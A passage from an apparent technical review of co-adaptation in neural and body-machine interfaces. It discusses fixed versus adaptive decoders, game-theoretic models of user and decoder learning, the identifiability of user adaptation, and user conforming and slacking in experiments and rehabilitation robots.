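Let the loss L(E, D) be the control error when the user has encoder E and the machine has decoder D, plus a penalty for encoders that a person could not realistically produce. Without the penalty, the best encoder would drown out any noise with infinitely strong signals. Let (E\*, D\*) be the pair with the lowest loss. In co-adaptation, the user improves E for the current D, the machine improves D for the new E, and so on, but no pair they reach can have a lower loss than (E\*, D\*). An engineer who knows D\* can instead give it to the user and keep it fixed. A user who learns it perfectly arrives at E\*, which gives the lowest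 possible loss.

The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The user wants to minimise the mean squared error, and the engineer knows this.
- The signals depend linearly on the user's intention, with Gaussian noise whose size the engineer knows.
- The decoder is a Kalman filter that has settled into its steady state.
- The engineer knows which encoders the user can learn. Merel and colleagues assume that neural activity cannot get much stronger or depart far from its usual correlations.
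- The user eventually finds the best encoder for the decoder they have.

The comparison also concerns only final performance, so it ignores how long the user struggles on the way.

Two learners can do worse than one. Suppose the intended velocity has a variance of 1 and the user has two signals. Signal 1 has a noise variance of 1 and signal 2 only 0.25, but the user naturally uses signal 1 alone. The user can put strength into both signals, but the squares of the two strengths must add up to 1. With the natural encoder, E = (1, 0), the best decoder is D = (0.5, 0), and the mean squared error is 0.5. Neither the user nor the decoder can then reduce the error by changing alone. The decoder ignores signal 2, so using it would not help the user, and signal 2 contains only noise, so decoding it would not help either.

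An engineer who knows the noise levels would instead give the user the best fixed decoder, D = (0, 0.8). Once the user has learned E = (0, 1), the error is 0.2. Co-adaptation can also approach this error, but only if the user happens to put at least a little strength into signal 2 at the start. When the user and decoder take turns making their best response to each other, the strength of signal 2 relative to signal 1 quadruples every round. If it starts at 1%, signal 2 is about ten times as strong as signal 1 after five rounds, and the error approaches 0.2.

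Merel and colleagues tested whether people can learn such precomputed decoders. Able-bodied participants moved their hands to drive simulated neurons, and a decoder turned the neurons' activity into the position of a cursor on a line. By design, the natural strategy of moving both hands together to the left or right produced noisy signals, while less obvious movements produced cleaner ones. Participants generally hit targets faster with the precomputed decoder than with one fitted to the natural movement. The main exception was a condition in which two participants already preferred to move one hand, which happened to produce a clean signal. People can therefore learn an unnatural decoder that makes better use of their signals. But both decoders were fixed, so the experiment did not test whether a precomputed decoder matches or beats an adaptive one.

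### When co-adaptation can win

Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In his model, the machine has no direct access to what the user intends or how the user learns. He compares the user's total loss over T steps with a co-adaptive decoder to the lowest total the user could have achieved with a fixed decoder. He assumes that the possible outputs are countable, like the letters on a keyboard, and that changing a single output changes the total loss by at most a fixed amount, ℓ.

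Co-adaptation then beats the fixed decoder with probability at least 1 − δ if

(co-adaptive loss) + ℓM√(2T ln(2/δ)) < (expected lowest loss with the fixed decoder)

M is at least 1 and grows when each output depends more strongly on earlier ones. The middle term is a safety margin for chance.

Suppose the user makes 1,000 selections, each error adds 1 to the loss, and M = 1. For 95% confidence, the margin is √(2,000 × ln 40), or about 86. If a user who learned the fixed decoder as well as possible would be expected to make 200 errors, the co-adaptive system must make fewer than 114 to meet the condition. With M = 3, the margin is about 258, so even a co-adaptive system that made no errors would not meet it. Outputs may well depend on one another when both the user and the decoder are learning from them, so the margin could be large in practice.

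The theorem does not show that any particular algorithm meets its condition. Rabadi acknowledges that the expected loss with the fixed decoder is "not accessible in general", though he suggests approximating it from the user's learning rate. A machine that doesn't know the user's intentions also can't count its own errors, although researchers can when they set the targets.

The two results are compatible because they compare co-adaptation with different fixed decoders. Rabadi's can be any fixed decoder, including a bad one, while Merel and colleagues' is the best possible one. For example, a user might make 20 errors per 100 selections with a decoder fitted on the first day, 10 with a co-adaptive decoder, and 8 after fully learning the best fixed decoder. Co-adaptation would then beat the first-day decoder but not the best fixed one. If a user could learn a fixed decoder well enough to make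 no errors, Rabadi's condition could never hold.

In practice, nobody knows the best decoder in advance. Engineers can estimate the noise in each channel during calibration, but they can't predict which new signals a person will be able to produce after weeks of practice. The signals also drift, so the best decoder on the first day is not the best one a month later, whereas Merel and colleagues assume constant noise. These two problems are the main reasons to adapt a decoder in use, and both appear in the experiments. Orsborn's monkeys needed decoder updates when their neurons changed, and Wimpff's network improved far more from tracking signal shifts than from fine-tuning.

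Merel and colleagues point out that co-adaptation is also harder when engineers do not know the user's aims or limits, because they will struggle to choose a good rule for updating the decoder. A decoder that updates slowly may not keep up as users try new strategies, and one that updates quickly will fit noise.

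## What decides where the user and the decoder settle?

An engineer has to choose how fast a decoder updates without knowing how the user will respond, and researchers have tried to predict that response with two mathematical models. *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2017) treats the person and the machine as linear learners that reduce the same loss. In simulations, the pair easily stalled or became uncoordinated at some settings but converged quickly over a broad range of others, where the machine learned at a medium rate and the person's rate made little difference. When people then steered a distorted cursor with an adaptive decoder, medium decoder rates again gave the best performance and the best ratings.

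In 2021, Maneeshika Madduri, Samuel Burden and Amy Orsborn modeled the user and the decoder as learners, each with its own loss. This makes co-adaptation a game in the mathematical sense, because each side's best choice depends on the other's. Madduri's *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2024) sets out the full model and tests it on people. The team published the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

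### The game

In the simplest version, the user produces one signal and the decoder has one weight. The target is at position τ. The encoder is a single number E, so the signal is u = Eτ, and the decoder puts the cursor at y = Du = DEτ. Each side tries to minimise the squared error plus an effort penalty:

user's cost = (τ − DEτ)² + λ_E E²

decoder's cost = (τ − DEτ)² + λ_D D²

The number λ_E describes how much the user dislikes producing strong signals, and nobody can set it. The engineer chooses λ_D, the penalty on the decoder's "effort." A computer can apply a large weight as easily as a small one, so this penalty only keeps the weight small.

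At an equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing alone. The slope of each cost with respect to that side's own number must therefore be zero:

λ_E E = τ²D(1 − DE)

λ_D D = τ²E(1 − DE)

If we multiply the user's equation by E and the decoder's by D, the right-hand sides become identical, so λ_E E² = λ_D D². Putting this back into either equation gives

DE = 1 − √(λ_E λ_D)/τ²

E/D = √(λ_D/λ_E)

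The product DE determines how close the cursor gets to the target, and the ratio E/D determines who does the work. Madduri solves the case with equal penalties, but the same equations cover unequal ones. Here are some results for a target at 1 and a user penalty of 0.1:

| Decoder penalty | User's gain E | Decoder's gain D | User's effort E² | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.48 | 0.0025 |
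| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the decoder's penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the user's effort by 78% and makes the cursor less accurate. The user takes on this extra work because their best response to a weight of 0.63 is 1.26. At a penalty of 10, their best response is to make no effort.

The model behind the table has no noise, so the smallest possible penalty may not work as well in practice as it seems to in the table. A real decoder amplifies noise along with the signal, so a large weight would reduce the user's muscle effort but make the cursor jitter.

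### Several places to settle

The game has more than one equilibrium. With both penalties at 0.1, E = D = −0.95 works exactly as well as E = D = 0.95, because the user pushes the wrong way and the decoder reverses it. E = D = 0 is also an equilibrium. There the user sends no signal and the decoder ignores any signal, so neither can improve performance by changing alone. As long as √(λ_E λ_D) is smaller than τ², however, this equilibrium is unstable, and almost any small disturbance sends the pair towards one of the other two, depending on where the pair starts.

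Extra signals add many more equilibria. Madduri simulated a user with ten channels and penalties of 0.25, and the cursor settled at 0.75 of the distance to the target, as the equations predict. With equal penalties, the decoder's weight on each channel ends up matching how strongly the user drives it. The equations fix the total strength, but any mixture of channels with that total is an equilibrium. In the model, the penalties therefore determine the user's total effort, while the starting point determines how that effort is divided among the muscles.

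The outcome also changes if one side anticipates the other's response. With both penalties at 0.1, a decoder that anticipated the user's best response would choose a weight of 0.70, and the user would respond with a gain of 1.19. The user's effort would rise from 0.90 to 1.42 and the squared error from 0.01 to 0.03. If the user anticipated the decoder's response instead, the two values would swap and the decoder would make the extra effort. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023) tested algorithms that let a machine select which of several such outcomes the pair reaches.

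### Why both sides need a penalty

Without penalties, every pair with DE = 1 is perfect, however hard the user has to work. If a disturbance moves the pair from one of these combinations to another, nothing brings it back. In Madduri's stability calculation, such a disturbance stays the same size between updates, so a long run of random disturbances could move the pair to a combination that tires the user, with no visible change in the cursor.

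If only the user has a penalty, the user eases off slightly, the decoder raises its weight to compensate, and the user can then ease off again. The weight keeps growing, though more and more slowly, and in a real device the noise would grow with it. If only the decoder has a penalty, its weight shrinks and the user's signals have to grow.

### How fast each side can learn

Madduri models learning by assuming that each side repeatedly moves its own number down the slope of its own cost, with step sizes set by the learning rates α_E and α_D. A user cannot calculate the slope without knowing D, so the simulated learners estimate it by trying small random changes and checking whether their cost falls. They reached the predicted equilibria. Madduri acknowledges that it is debatable whether a brain could do this.

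With a target at 1 and both penalties at 0.5, the pair settles if both learning rates are between 0 and 1, and settles fastest if both are 0.5. Neither side's limit depends on the other's learning rate here, but this is a peculiarity of the value 0.5. With both penalties at 0.1, the same calculation shows that the pair settles only if

α_E + α_D − 0.36 α_E α_D < 1

The faster the user learns, the lower the limit on the decoder's learning rate. The decoder's rate can be as high as 0.93 when the user's is 0.1, but only 0.61 when the user's is 0.5 and 0.15 when it is 0.9. The limit falls for the same reason that two full corrections overshot the target in the earlier example with two signals.

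### When the machine has no goal to aim at

Both models assume that the machine knows the target. De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, drops this assumption for interfaces that turn body movements into cursor movements. The simulated user learns to repeat whatever visibly moves the cursor. An action q earns the reward

r = |Bq|²/|q|²

where B is the interface's mapping, so r is the share of the action that gets through to the cursor. If B reads only the first of two sensors, the action (3, 4) earns 9/25 = 0.36 and the action (5, 0) earns 1. Meanwhile the interface keeps adjusting B to capture the movements the user makes most.

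Nothing in this loop refers to a task, so where it settles depends on the habits of the user and the decoder. It can settle somewhere useless, with the simulated user moving along a single line, which earns a high reward but cannot steer a cursor in two dimensions. De Santis has to constrain the user's movements to prevent this, much as Madduri has to penalize effort. In simulations that vary the user's and the decoder's learning rates, co-adaptation does better than user learning alone, but only for a user who learns as the model assumes.

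### Fourteen people and an adaptive muscle decoder

Madduri's team tested the game with the muscle-controlled cursor that Gillam describes. Fourteen volunteers with no known movement disorders each wore 64 electrodes and followed a target that moved unpredictably. Each completed 16 five-minute trials, and the decoder began every trial with small random weights.

About every 18 seconds the computer searched for the weights D\* that minimised the following cost over the most recent data:

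Σ|Du − x̂|² + λ_D|D|²

The intention label x̂ pointed from the cursor to the target. The computer then blended the result with the current decoder, as SmoothBatch does, giving the current decoder weight ρ.

The team compared slow adaptation (ρ = 0.75) with fast adaptation (ρ = 0.25), a low penalty (100) with a high one (1,000), and two sets of starting weights. Each participant was tested on all eight combinations in random order, then on all eight again after a break.

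To track how users adapted, Madduri estimated each person's encoder for every 20-second segment of data, using a regression that predicted the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the cursor's errors in position and velocity. Passing the predicted signals through the decoder reproduced the cursor's velocity with an R² of 0.75.

**Speed of adaptation.** Tracking improved during the trials, but significantly less when the decoder adapted quickly than when it adapted slowly. The estimated encoders also changed less over a trial with the fast decoder. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have adapted too quickly for users to match.

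Noise could also explain the harm from fast updates. Each update of the fast decoder took three quarters of its value from a fit to about 20 seconds of data. The fit had to set 128 weights, so it may have picked up accidental patterns in the muscle signals. In the one-dimensional game, blending of this kind settles at either speed as long as the user doesn't overshoot. The experiment therefore shows that very fast updates do harm, but not that the instability in the model is the cause. It also doesn't identify the best speed. In pilot tests, ρ = 0.5 did not differ significantly from 0.75, and the team tested nothing slower.

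Earlier evidence also points against large updates. Madduri cites a 2009 experiment by Danziger and colleagues in which people steered a simulated two-joint arm by moving their fingers in a data glove. When the computer recalculated the mapping from fingers to arm with a formula that fits all the data at once, people did worse than those whose mapping never changed. People whose mapping changed by small gradient steps did better than the fixed-mapping group, but that group caught up after long training. This is consistent with the argument that a good fixed decoder is hard to improve on.

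Many of the best adaptive decoders for brain implants update rapidly, so fast adaptation is not always harmful. Madduri suggests that experienced implant users may learn at different rates from people new to muscle-based control. Burden's laboratory has tried adjusting the decoder's adaptation rate to each person during use, but it is still unclear whether the rate should rise or fall as the person improves. A higher rate fits the decoder to the person sooner, while a lower one gives them a steadier decoder to practise with.

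**Effort penalty.** The high penalty produced smaller decoder weights, as intended, and the estimated encoders were larger, as the game predicts. Tracking improved by similar amounts with both penalties, and the difference was not significant. In the game, a higher penalty also increases the error, but the team had chosen two penalties that it expected not to affect tracking, which partly explains the lack of a difference.

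Under the high penalty, the encoders grew by less than the decoder shrank, and the cursor moved more slowly. With the extra gain of the low-penalty decoder, some people relaxed and kept about the same cursor speed, others kept up their effort and moved the cursor faster, and the rest did some of both. The model has no term for cursor speed, so it cannot represent a person's preference between less effort and more speed.

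Whether an engineer should move work onto the user depends on what the interface is for. Someone who wears a prosthesis all day would want to save energy, but a patient in rehabilitation may need to use a weak muscle more. Burden told Gillam that an interface could prompt muscle activity that is hard to ask for in words.

**Starting weights.** Decoders started with either all-positive or all-negative weights. In the game model, these could lead to mirror-image solutions, but tracking did not depend on which set was used. After 16 updates, even the slow decoder kept only about 1% of its starting weights. Madduri also combined decoders from trials with one set of weights with encoders from trials with the other. Some of these mismatched pairs fitted together slightly worse than matched ones, so the starting weights may have had a small influence on what people learned. People also expect certain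 movements to go with certain directions, which would work against a complete reversal.

*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a study of people interacting with a robot, gives some independent support for the game approach. It compared the forces that participants applied with those a game model predicted. The average error was about 0.3 newton metres, mostly because the model underestimated human effort. It probably did so because it ignored noise in people's senses and movements, which the one-dimensional game also leaves out. Participants did adjust skilfully to changes in the robot's contribution.

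### Did the user change, or only the estimate?

The conclusions about users depend on the estimated encoders, but Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that these estimates do not uniquely identify how the user adapted. The decoder is known exactly, but the encoder has to be inferred from behaviour that the decoder has already influenced.

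Waggoner's proof constructs two users who produce the same estimates. One has a fixed encoder E\*, and the other's encoder keeps changing in ways that cancel out within each window of data. Suppose a window has four time steps, the quantity the user responds to is 1 at each step, and E\* is 2. The fixed user produces the signals 2, 2, 2 and 2. The other user's encoder changes from 1.5 to 2.5 halfway through, producing 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The regression estimates the encoder as 2 for both users.

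This construction hides only changes that cancel out within a window. A lasting change would appear in later windows, so the proof alone is not enough to dismiss the trends that Madduri reports.

The opposite mistake, in which the estimate changes but the person does not, is more troublesome. Waggoner points out that a new decoder changes the situations a user encounters, which can alter the estimate even if the user responds to each situation as before. For example, suppose a person's muscle signal equals the cursor's error but cannot exceed 1 in either direction. When the errors are 2 to either side, the regression gives an encoder of 0.5. When they are 0.5 to either side, it gives 1. If a better decoder shrinks the errors from 2 to 0.5, the estimated encoder doubles although the person has learned nothing.

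Madduri's regression has a further problem of this kind, because one of its inputs already contains the decoder's output. The cursor's velocity is ẏ = Du, and the regression predicts u partly from the target's velocity, τ̇, and the velocity error, τ̇ − ẏ. With a single muscle signal and measurements from the same instant,

u = ẏ/D = (1/D)τ̇ − (1/D)(τ̇ − ẏ)

This holds for any user, even one who tenses the muscle at random, so the regression would always return 1/D and −1/D. If the engineer halves D, the estimated encoder doubles even when the muscle activity stays the same. The high penalty made D smaller, so some of the apparent rise in user effort could be an artifact of the regression.

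The same arithmetic affects a test of how well users had learned the decoder. For perfect tracking, the decoder multiplied by the encoder's response to target velocity must equal the identity matrix. Madduri found that this product was close to the identity with the slow decoder and further from it with the fast one. But in the equation above, the encoder's response is 1/D, so its product with the decoder D is 1 for every user.

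The predicted signals reproduced the cursor's velocity with an R² of 0.75 rather than 1, so the real recordings do not follow the equation exactly. Small timing differences could explain the gap. Comparing the strength of the recorded muscle signals under the two penalties would show how much of the effort result is real.

The comparisons that do not use the estimated encoders still hold. The computer set the decoder and every participant experienced every combination, so we can safely say that fast updates worsened tracking and that the high penalty slowed the cursor. There is also good evidence that people learned, because tracking error in the middle and at the end of trials was lower in the second half of the session, even though each trial began with random decoder weights and the same eight combinations were repeated. Claims about what users were minimising, or how much they changed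 under each decoder, are less certain. Waggoner recommends treating such results as facts about the user and decoder together.

Waggoner proposes adding random probes to the decoder:

D̃ = D + δ

Here δ is a small random change, or probe, that does not depend on anything the user has done. Ordinarily the decoder, the errors and the user's responses all change together. A probe changes the cursor's behaviour at random moments, so researchers can compare how the user responds to similar probes early and late in a session. A different response would be evidence that the user had changed. Probes that varied within each window would also break the fixed relationship between u and ẏ. The probes would have to be large enough to measure but small enough not to spoil control, and they would still not reveal changes that cancel out within a window.

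To catch those changes, researchers would need shorter windows or a model of how the user's strategy develops from moment to moment. Waggoner suggests a model whose hidden state represents the user's current strategy and changes with experience, though it would need firm assumptions about how that state can change. Longer experiments that do not keep restarting the decoder could also help separate brief adjustments from lasting learning. In Madduri's experiment, no participant used a decoder for more than five minutes before it restarted from random weights.

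## Do users come to fit the system's model of them?

Every decoder contains assumptions about which signals its user will produce and what they mean. Control improves if the user's signals come to match those assumptions. A rising score does not show whether the user has gained a skill, learned to produce signals that this one decoder reads easily, or begun to leave more of the work to the machine.

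### Skill, conforming and slacking

Skill is the ability to do what one wants with a device. Conforming is a change in the user's signals towards the ones the decoder reads best. Slacking is a drop in the user's own output because the machine does more. They can occur together, but each needs its own measurement:

| Change in the user | Measurement | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Hold the decoder and any assistance constant, and test the user on new tasks and after a break | The user does better than before |
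| Conforming | Apply both the familiar decoder and a different one to the same signals | The signals become clearer mainly to the familiar decoder |
| Slacking | Record force, muscle activity or signal strength, or remove the assistance for a few trials | The user's output falls while the results stay good, and performance drops without help |

Testing users with a different decoder is informative because their skill can be very specific to the decoder they practiced with. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys did worse when a refitted decoder replaced the familiar one, although two such decoders can predict arm movements equally well.

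Users can also come to fit the decoder's model without becoming more skilled. Suppose a person controls a robotic hand with four commands, and the decoder identifies 80% of them correctly. The person stops using the two commands the decoder confuses most, and accuracy rises to 95%. The person can now do less with the hand, and each command also conveys less information. If the commands in use are equally common and errors are spread evenly among the others, the information per command falls from 0.96 bits to 0.71.

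### Adaptive decoders and the number of neurons that matter

Rajeswaran, Payeur and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive sensory-motor perturbations influence learned neural representations*, asked how an adaptive decoder affects a user's neural activity over days of practice. They reanalysed recordings from the two monkeys in Orsborn's experiment, whose decoders changed occasionally, and compared them with recordings from Ganguly and Carmena's two monkeys, whose decoders stayed fixed. The fullest account is in Rajeswaran's doctoral thesis (2026), *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning*.

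The analysis had three steps:

1. For an early and a late day of practice, the researchers fitted a classifier that predicted which of eight targets the monkey was reaching for. It used the activity of the units that the decoder read, where a unit is one neuron or a few that an electrode picks up together.
2. They tested each unit alone and ranked the units by how well they predicted the target.
3. They added the units to the classifier one at a time, starting with the best, and counted how many it took to reach 80% of that day's highest accuracy.

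The count fell between the early and the late day in all ten series of practice with adaptive decoders, but in neither of the two available series with fixed decoders. The monkeys with adaptive decoders had concentrated information about the task in fewer units.

The count is relative to each day's highest accuracy, so it does not show that the other units lost information. The classifier's accuracy rose over the series, entirely because of the best units. These units also became sufficient to reconstruct the cursor's velocity. Units that the electrodes recorded but the decoder did not use showed no significant gain.

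Patterns of joint neural activity showed the same concentration. Late in practice, the weaker half of the patterns, which accounted for 16–22% of the variation in activity, predicted the target better than the stronger half. A method that follows only the strongest patterns from day to day could therefore miss much of what the monkey had learned.

### How a decoder could change what the brain learns

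To correct an error, the brain has to work out which neurons caused it, which Dadarlat and colleagues call credit assignment. Each decoder update changes how strongly each neuron moves the cursor, and therefore which neurons the brain should adjust, even if cursor control is as good as before. The update also removes some of the errors that would have driven learning. Rajeswaran suggests that the decoder's early boost to performance may replace a fast kind of learning that depends on task errors. A slower kind, which changes the connections between neurons over days, would then continue with altered information about errors.

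The earlier example with a noisy and a cleaner signal shows how this could lead to concentration. As the user and the decoder kept responding to each other, the ratio of the cleaner signal's strength to the noisy one's quadrupled every round. If the decoder had stayed fixed after its first fit, the ratio would have quadrupled only once.

In the monkeys, the concentration did not depend on how many units the researchers had replaced or how much performance had improved. The classifier's accuracy showed no significant change around individual decoder updates. This fits a slow process, but it makes the link to the decoder harder to establish, so the team turned to simulation. They trained an artificial network of 100 units to move a simulated arm and then a cursor, with a decoder that read 12 of the units. They could test a fixed and an adaptive decoder from exactly the same starting network,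 which is impossible with an animal.

Late in training, the network needed 11 of its 12 ranked units to reach 80% of its best performance with a fixed decoder, but fewer with an adaptive one. Ending the decoder updates early tended to prevent this concentration of performance in fewer units, and spacing the updates further apart reduced it. The strongest updates, which gave the old and new parameters equal weight each time, also made final performance worse, probably because the update rule assumed that the intended movement was always towards the target, although the task also required stopping there.

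The simulation is needed because the animal comparison is weak. The two groups of monkeys used different types of decoder, and only two series used fixed decoders. Early control with the fixed decoders was so poor that the researchers had to compare the first and last 150 trials instead of whole days. Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote in the preprint that their findings "show" that assistive decoders manipulate error information. The thesis uses "suggest", which fits the evidence better because nobody measured error signals in the monkeys' brains.

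### What concentration could cost

Implants lose neurons over time, so a user who depends on a few of them may be vulnerable. Suppose a decoder reads 15 units whose contributions add up. If every unit contributes equally, losing any one removes about 7% of the information. If three units supply 80% of it, losing a random unit still removes 7% on average, but one loss in five removes 27% and the others remove less than 2%, so failures would be rarer and more abrupt.

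Rajeswaran noted the risk of losing important neurons but did not test it in the monkeys, and the simulation results are mixed. When the researchers let different subsets of units control the cursor, performance varied more between subsets with the fixed decoder than with the adaptive one. The fixed decoder had left a few units contributing very little, and adaptation reduced the harm they caused. Concentration might even help, because a compact signal could be easier to separate from the activity that accompanies other movements. Fixed decoders can be fragile too, as Ganguly and Carmena found when they disconnected three neurons.

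### A decoder that changed every four minutes

Orsborn's decoders changed slightly, and only every few days. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* describes an experiment with a decoder that changed far more often. The researchers randomly assigned 21 beginners to three EEG decoders, seven to each. Everyone completed 16 blocks of 20 trials within two hours, alternating between rest and imagined movement.

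- **The standard fixed decoder** read one electrode over the left motor cortex. It responded when the 8–13 Hz rhythm there weakened, as it normally does when people imagine moving the right hand. Participants saw a virtual hand open.
- **The unnatural fixed decoder** read one electrode at the top of the head and responded to the same weakening. Imagining foot movements or concentrating inwardly tends to strengthen the rhythm there, so the obvious strategies did not help. Participants saw a virtual tail and had to discover how to move it.
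- **The refitted decoder** read the whole scalp. After each block, which lasted a little over four minutes, the computer built a new decoder from the latest data.

Every group scored higher in the last four blocks than in the first four. To find out how people's brain activity had changed, the researchers compressed 645 measurements of the EEG into a three-dimensional map. They then found the difference between the average positions during rest and during imagery. They measured how much of this difference lay along the direction that the decoder read, and the angle between the difference and that direction.

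With the standard decoder, the readable part of the difference grew and the angle shrank. With the unnatural decoder, the angle shrank but the readable part did not grow significantly. Each significant change had p = 0.016, the smallest value a two-sided test can give with seven people, which implies that all seven changed in the same direction. With the refitted decoder, neither measure changed detectably (p = 0.47 and p = 0.82).

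In the standard group, the total difference between rest and imagery shrank, while the part of it that the decoder reads grew. Suppose the two states first differ by 3 units on a feature the decoder reads and 4 units on one it ignores, a total distance of 5. After practice they differ by 4 and 1, a total of about 4.1, so they are closer together but easier for the decoder to separate. This is a clear case of users conforming to the decoder. The researchers compare it to learning a movement, in which people strengthen the activity that matters and suppress the rest.

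They suggest two reasons why the refitted decoder had no such effect. It improved the scores by itself, so people had less need to adapt, and it changed so abruptly that people had no constant rule to learn. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys likewise formed no stable map when the researchers refitted the decoder every day.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of refitting, because the refitted decoder also read many more electrodes than the others. The group with the tail received different instructions, and the three-dimensional map preserved only about 20% of the variation in the features the decoders used. Seven people and two hours may also be too little to detect a small change. The researchers acknowledge that other studies with trial-by-trial updates have reported co-adaptation.

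The EEG decoder, which the computer rebuilt every few minutes, seems to have done the learning in place of its users. The monkeys' decoders changed only occasionally and left the monkeys learning for days, but probably influenced which neurons contributed most to control. The rate of updating may explain this difference, and control in the simulated networks was also less concentrated in a few neurons when updates were rarer. But the studies differed in species, recording method and what they measured. EEG sums the activity of so many neurons that it could not have revealed such a concentration.

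Users have to adapt most to a fixed decoder, because it never adapts to them. Frequent refitting requires the least adaptation from users, but it can also prevent them from learning.

### Movements that the interface ignores

People do not always conform even to a fixed decoder, because many different signals can produce the same output. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020), in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, strapped four motion sensors to the arms of 20 unimpaired volunteers and turned the eight signals into a cursor's position. Each person first moved their arms freely for 35 seconds. The computer then found the two combinations of signals that varied most and used them to control the cursor's horizontal and vertical position.

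Ten people practised reaching for 18 minutes with this map unchanged. For the other ten, the computer kept adjusting the map towards their current movements, and each movement lost most of its influence on the map after about a minute.

Both groups soon learned to confine their arm movements mostly to two dimensions, which is enough for a cursor on a screen. But the people with the fixed map did not settle on the two dimensions that it read:

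| | Fixed map | Adaptive map |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arm movement that the map read, first minute | 48% | 43% |
| Share of arm movement that the map read, last minute | 58% | 74% |
| Angle between the person's movements and the map, first minute | 60° | 61° |
| Angle between the person's movements and the map, last minute | 46° | 27° |

The changes in the fixed group were not statistically significant. By the end, its members still reached targets as quickly as the others, but they were less accurate two seconds after a target appeared. Both groups were equally good at following a moving target, which they had not practised. The fixed group had therefore gained a skill without conforming much. However, its members wasted movement, and people whose movements fitted the map poorly compensated by moving their arms more, which someone with paralysis may not be able to do.

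The adaptive map fit its users better because it moved towards them, but the users changed too. The main plane of their arm movements turned by 63° between the first and last minutes, which was not significantly different from the 50° in the fixed group. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi describe the users as "active negotiators of a common control strategy".

They propose reversing the method for therapy. An assistive device should follow the person's habits, but a therapist may want someone to use a weak arm or a movement they have been avoiding. The map could gradually shift away from the established pattern, so that the person has to follow the map. In earlier work they cite, abrupt changes to such a map restored symmetry of movement in two people with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck. Their own experiment tested only a map that followed its users, so the evidence for guiding people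 in this way was still very limited.

### Speaking so that the decoder understands

Users of speech interfaces can produce the same word in many ways. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) write that users may alter their timing, exaggerate features the decoder can detect, or switch between attempting to speak and imagining the sounds. For example, a person whose decoder confuses "pat" with "bat" might try to pronounce a longer, more forceful p. Such strategies can improve control even if the resulting brain activity no longer resembles that of ordinary speech.

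The review cites no experiment that measured these strategies. The closest evidence it cites is a 2025 study by Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti, in which people learned to control an interface by imagining syllables. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), another review, reports that the experiment lasted five days and used two syllables. Continuous feedback helped people learn, but the benefit varied considerably between them. Khajehnejad and colleagues add that this kind of practice changed where on the scalp and at which frequencies the useful signals appeared. These results show that people can adapt their imagined speech to an interface. It is plausible that implant users exaggerate their speech in conversation, but this has not been measured.

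Language models make the question harder because they can turn unclear signals into fluent sentences. An improvement may come from the user, an updated decoder or a better language model, and Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend reporting each contribution separately. Researchers could do this by also scoring the decoder's output with the language model switched off. If that score rises over months with an unchanged decoder, the user's signals have become clearer. If it falls while the final text stays accurate, the user may be relying on the language model to correct the decoder's errors, although signal drift could have the same effect.

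### Letting the machine do the work

The clearest evidence of slacking comes from rehabilitation robots. *Optimizing Compliant Model Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* reports tests of Pneu-WREX, an arm therapy robot, with people who had had a stroke. When they could, they reduced their own output and let the robot complete the movement. They participated more when the researchers added a term to the controller that reduced the robot's force whenever errors were small, an approach therapists call assistance as needed.

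In 2009 David Reinkensmeyer and colleagues described slacking with a model of how a person's output changes from one movement to the next:

u(n+1) = f u(n) + g e(n)

Here u is the person's output, e is how far the movement fell short, and g is how strongly the person responds to that error. The forgetting factor f, slightly below 1, is the fraction of the output that carries over to the next movement. Errors push the output back up, and without them it shrinks with each movement. With f = 0.9, ten error-free movements reduce it to 35% of its starting value.

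The same rule follows if a person gradually reduces a combined measure of error and effort, as Madduri's simulated users do. Forgetting then reflects the penalty on effort, and the person makes less effort whenever this does not worsen the result.

Now suppose a robot follows a rule of the same form. Its output r also responds to the error and has its own forgetting factor. The movement needs a total output of 1, so e = 1 − u − r. If the person has f = 0.9 and both sides have g = 0.2, they settle at these values:

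| Robot's behaviour | Robot's forgetting factor | Person's output | Robot's output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | – | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Withdraws help quickly | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Withdraws help as fast as the person | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Never withdraws help | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The movements look best in the last row, where the person does nothing. The robot removes every error, so nothing counteracts the person's forgetting. In this model, the person does more than half of the work only if the robot forgets faster than the person does.

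Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, based their method of assisting walking on a computational model of how people learn movements. They noted that earlier attempts to automate assistance as needed had not used such models. Their approach treats recovery from an injury as learning a new relationship between motor commands and the resulting movements.

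Slacking is a problem in therapy because people need to practise the movements they want to recover, but reducing effort may be the whole purpose of a device for daily use. When Madduri's decoder amplified muscle signals more, some people relaxed and kept the same cursor speed, which would be a sensible choice for anyone wearing a prosthesis all day. However, a person who makes less effort also gives the device less information about what they want.

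### Conforming as a normal part of using a tool

People conform to the tools they learn to use. A typist's fingers follow the layout of the keyboard, and a violinist's hand takes a shape it otherwise would not. Users conform to a fixed decoder in the same way, and the volunteers who learned to move a virtual tail did something similar.

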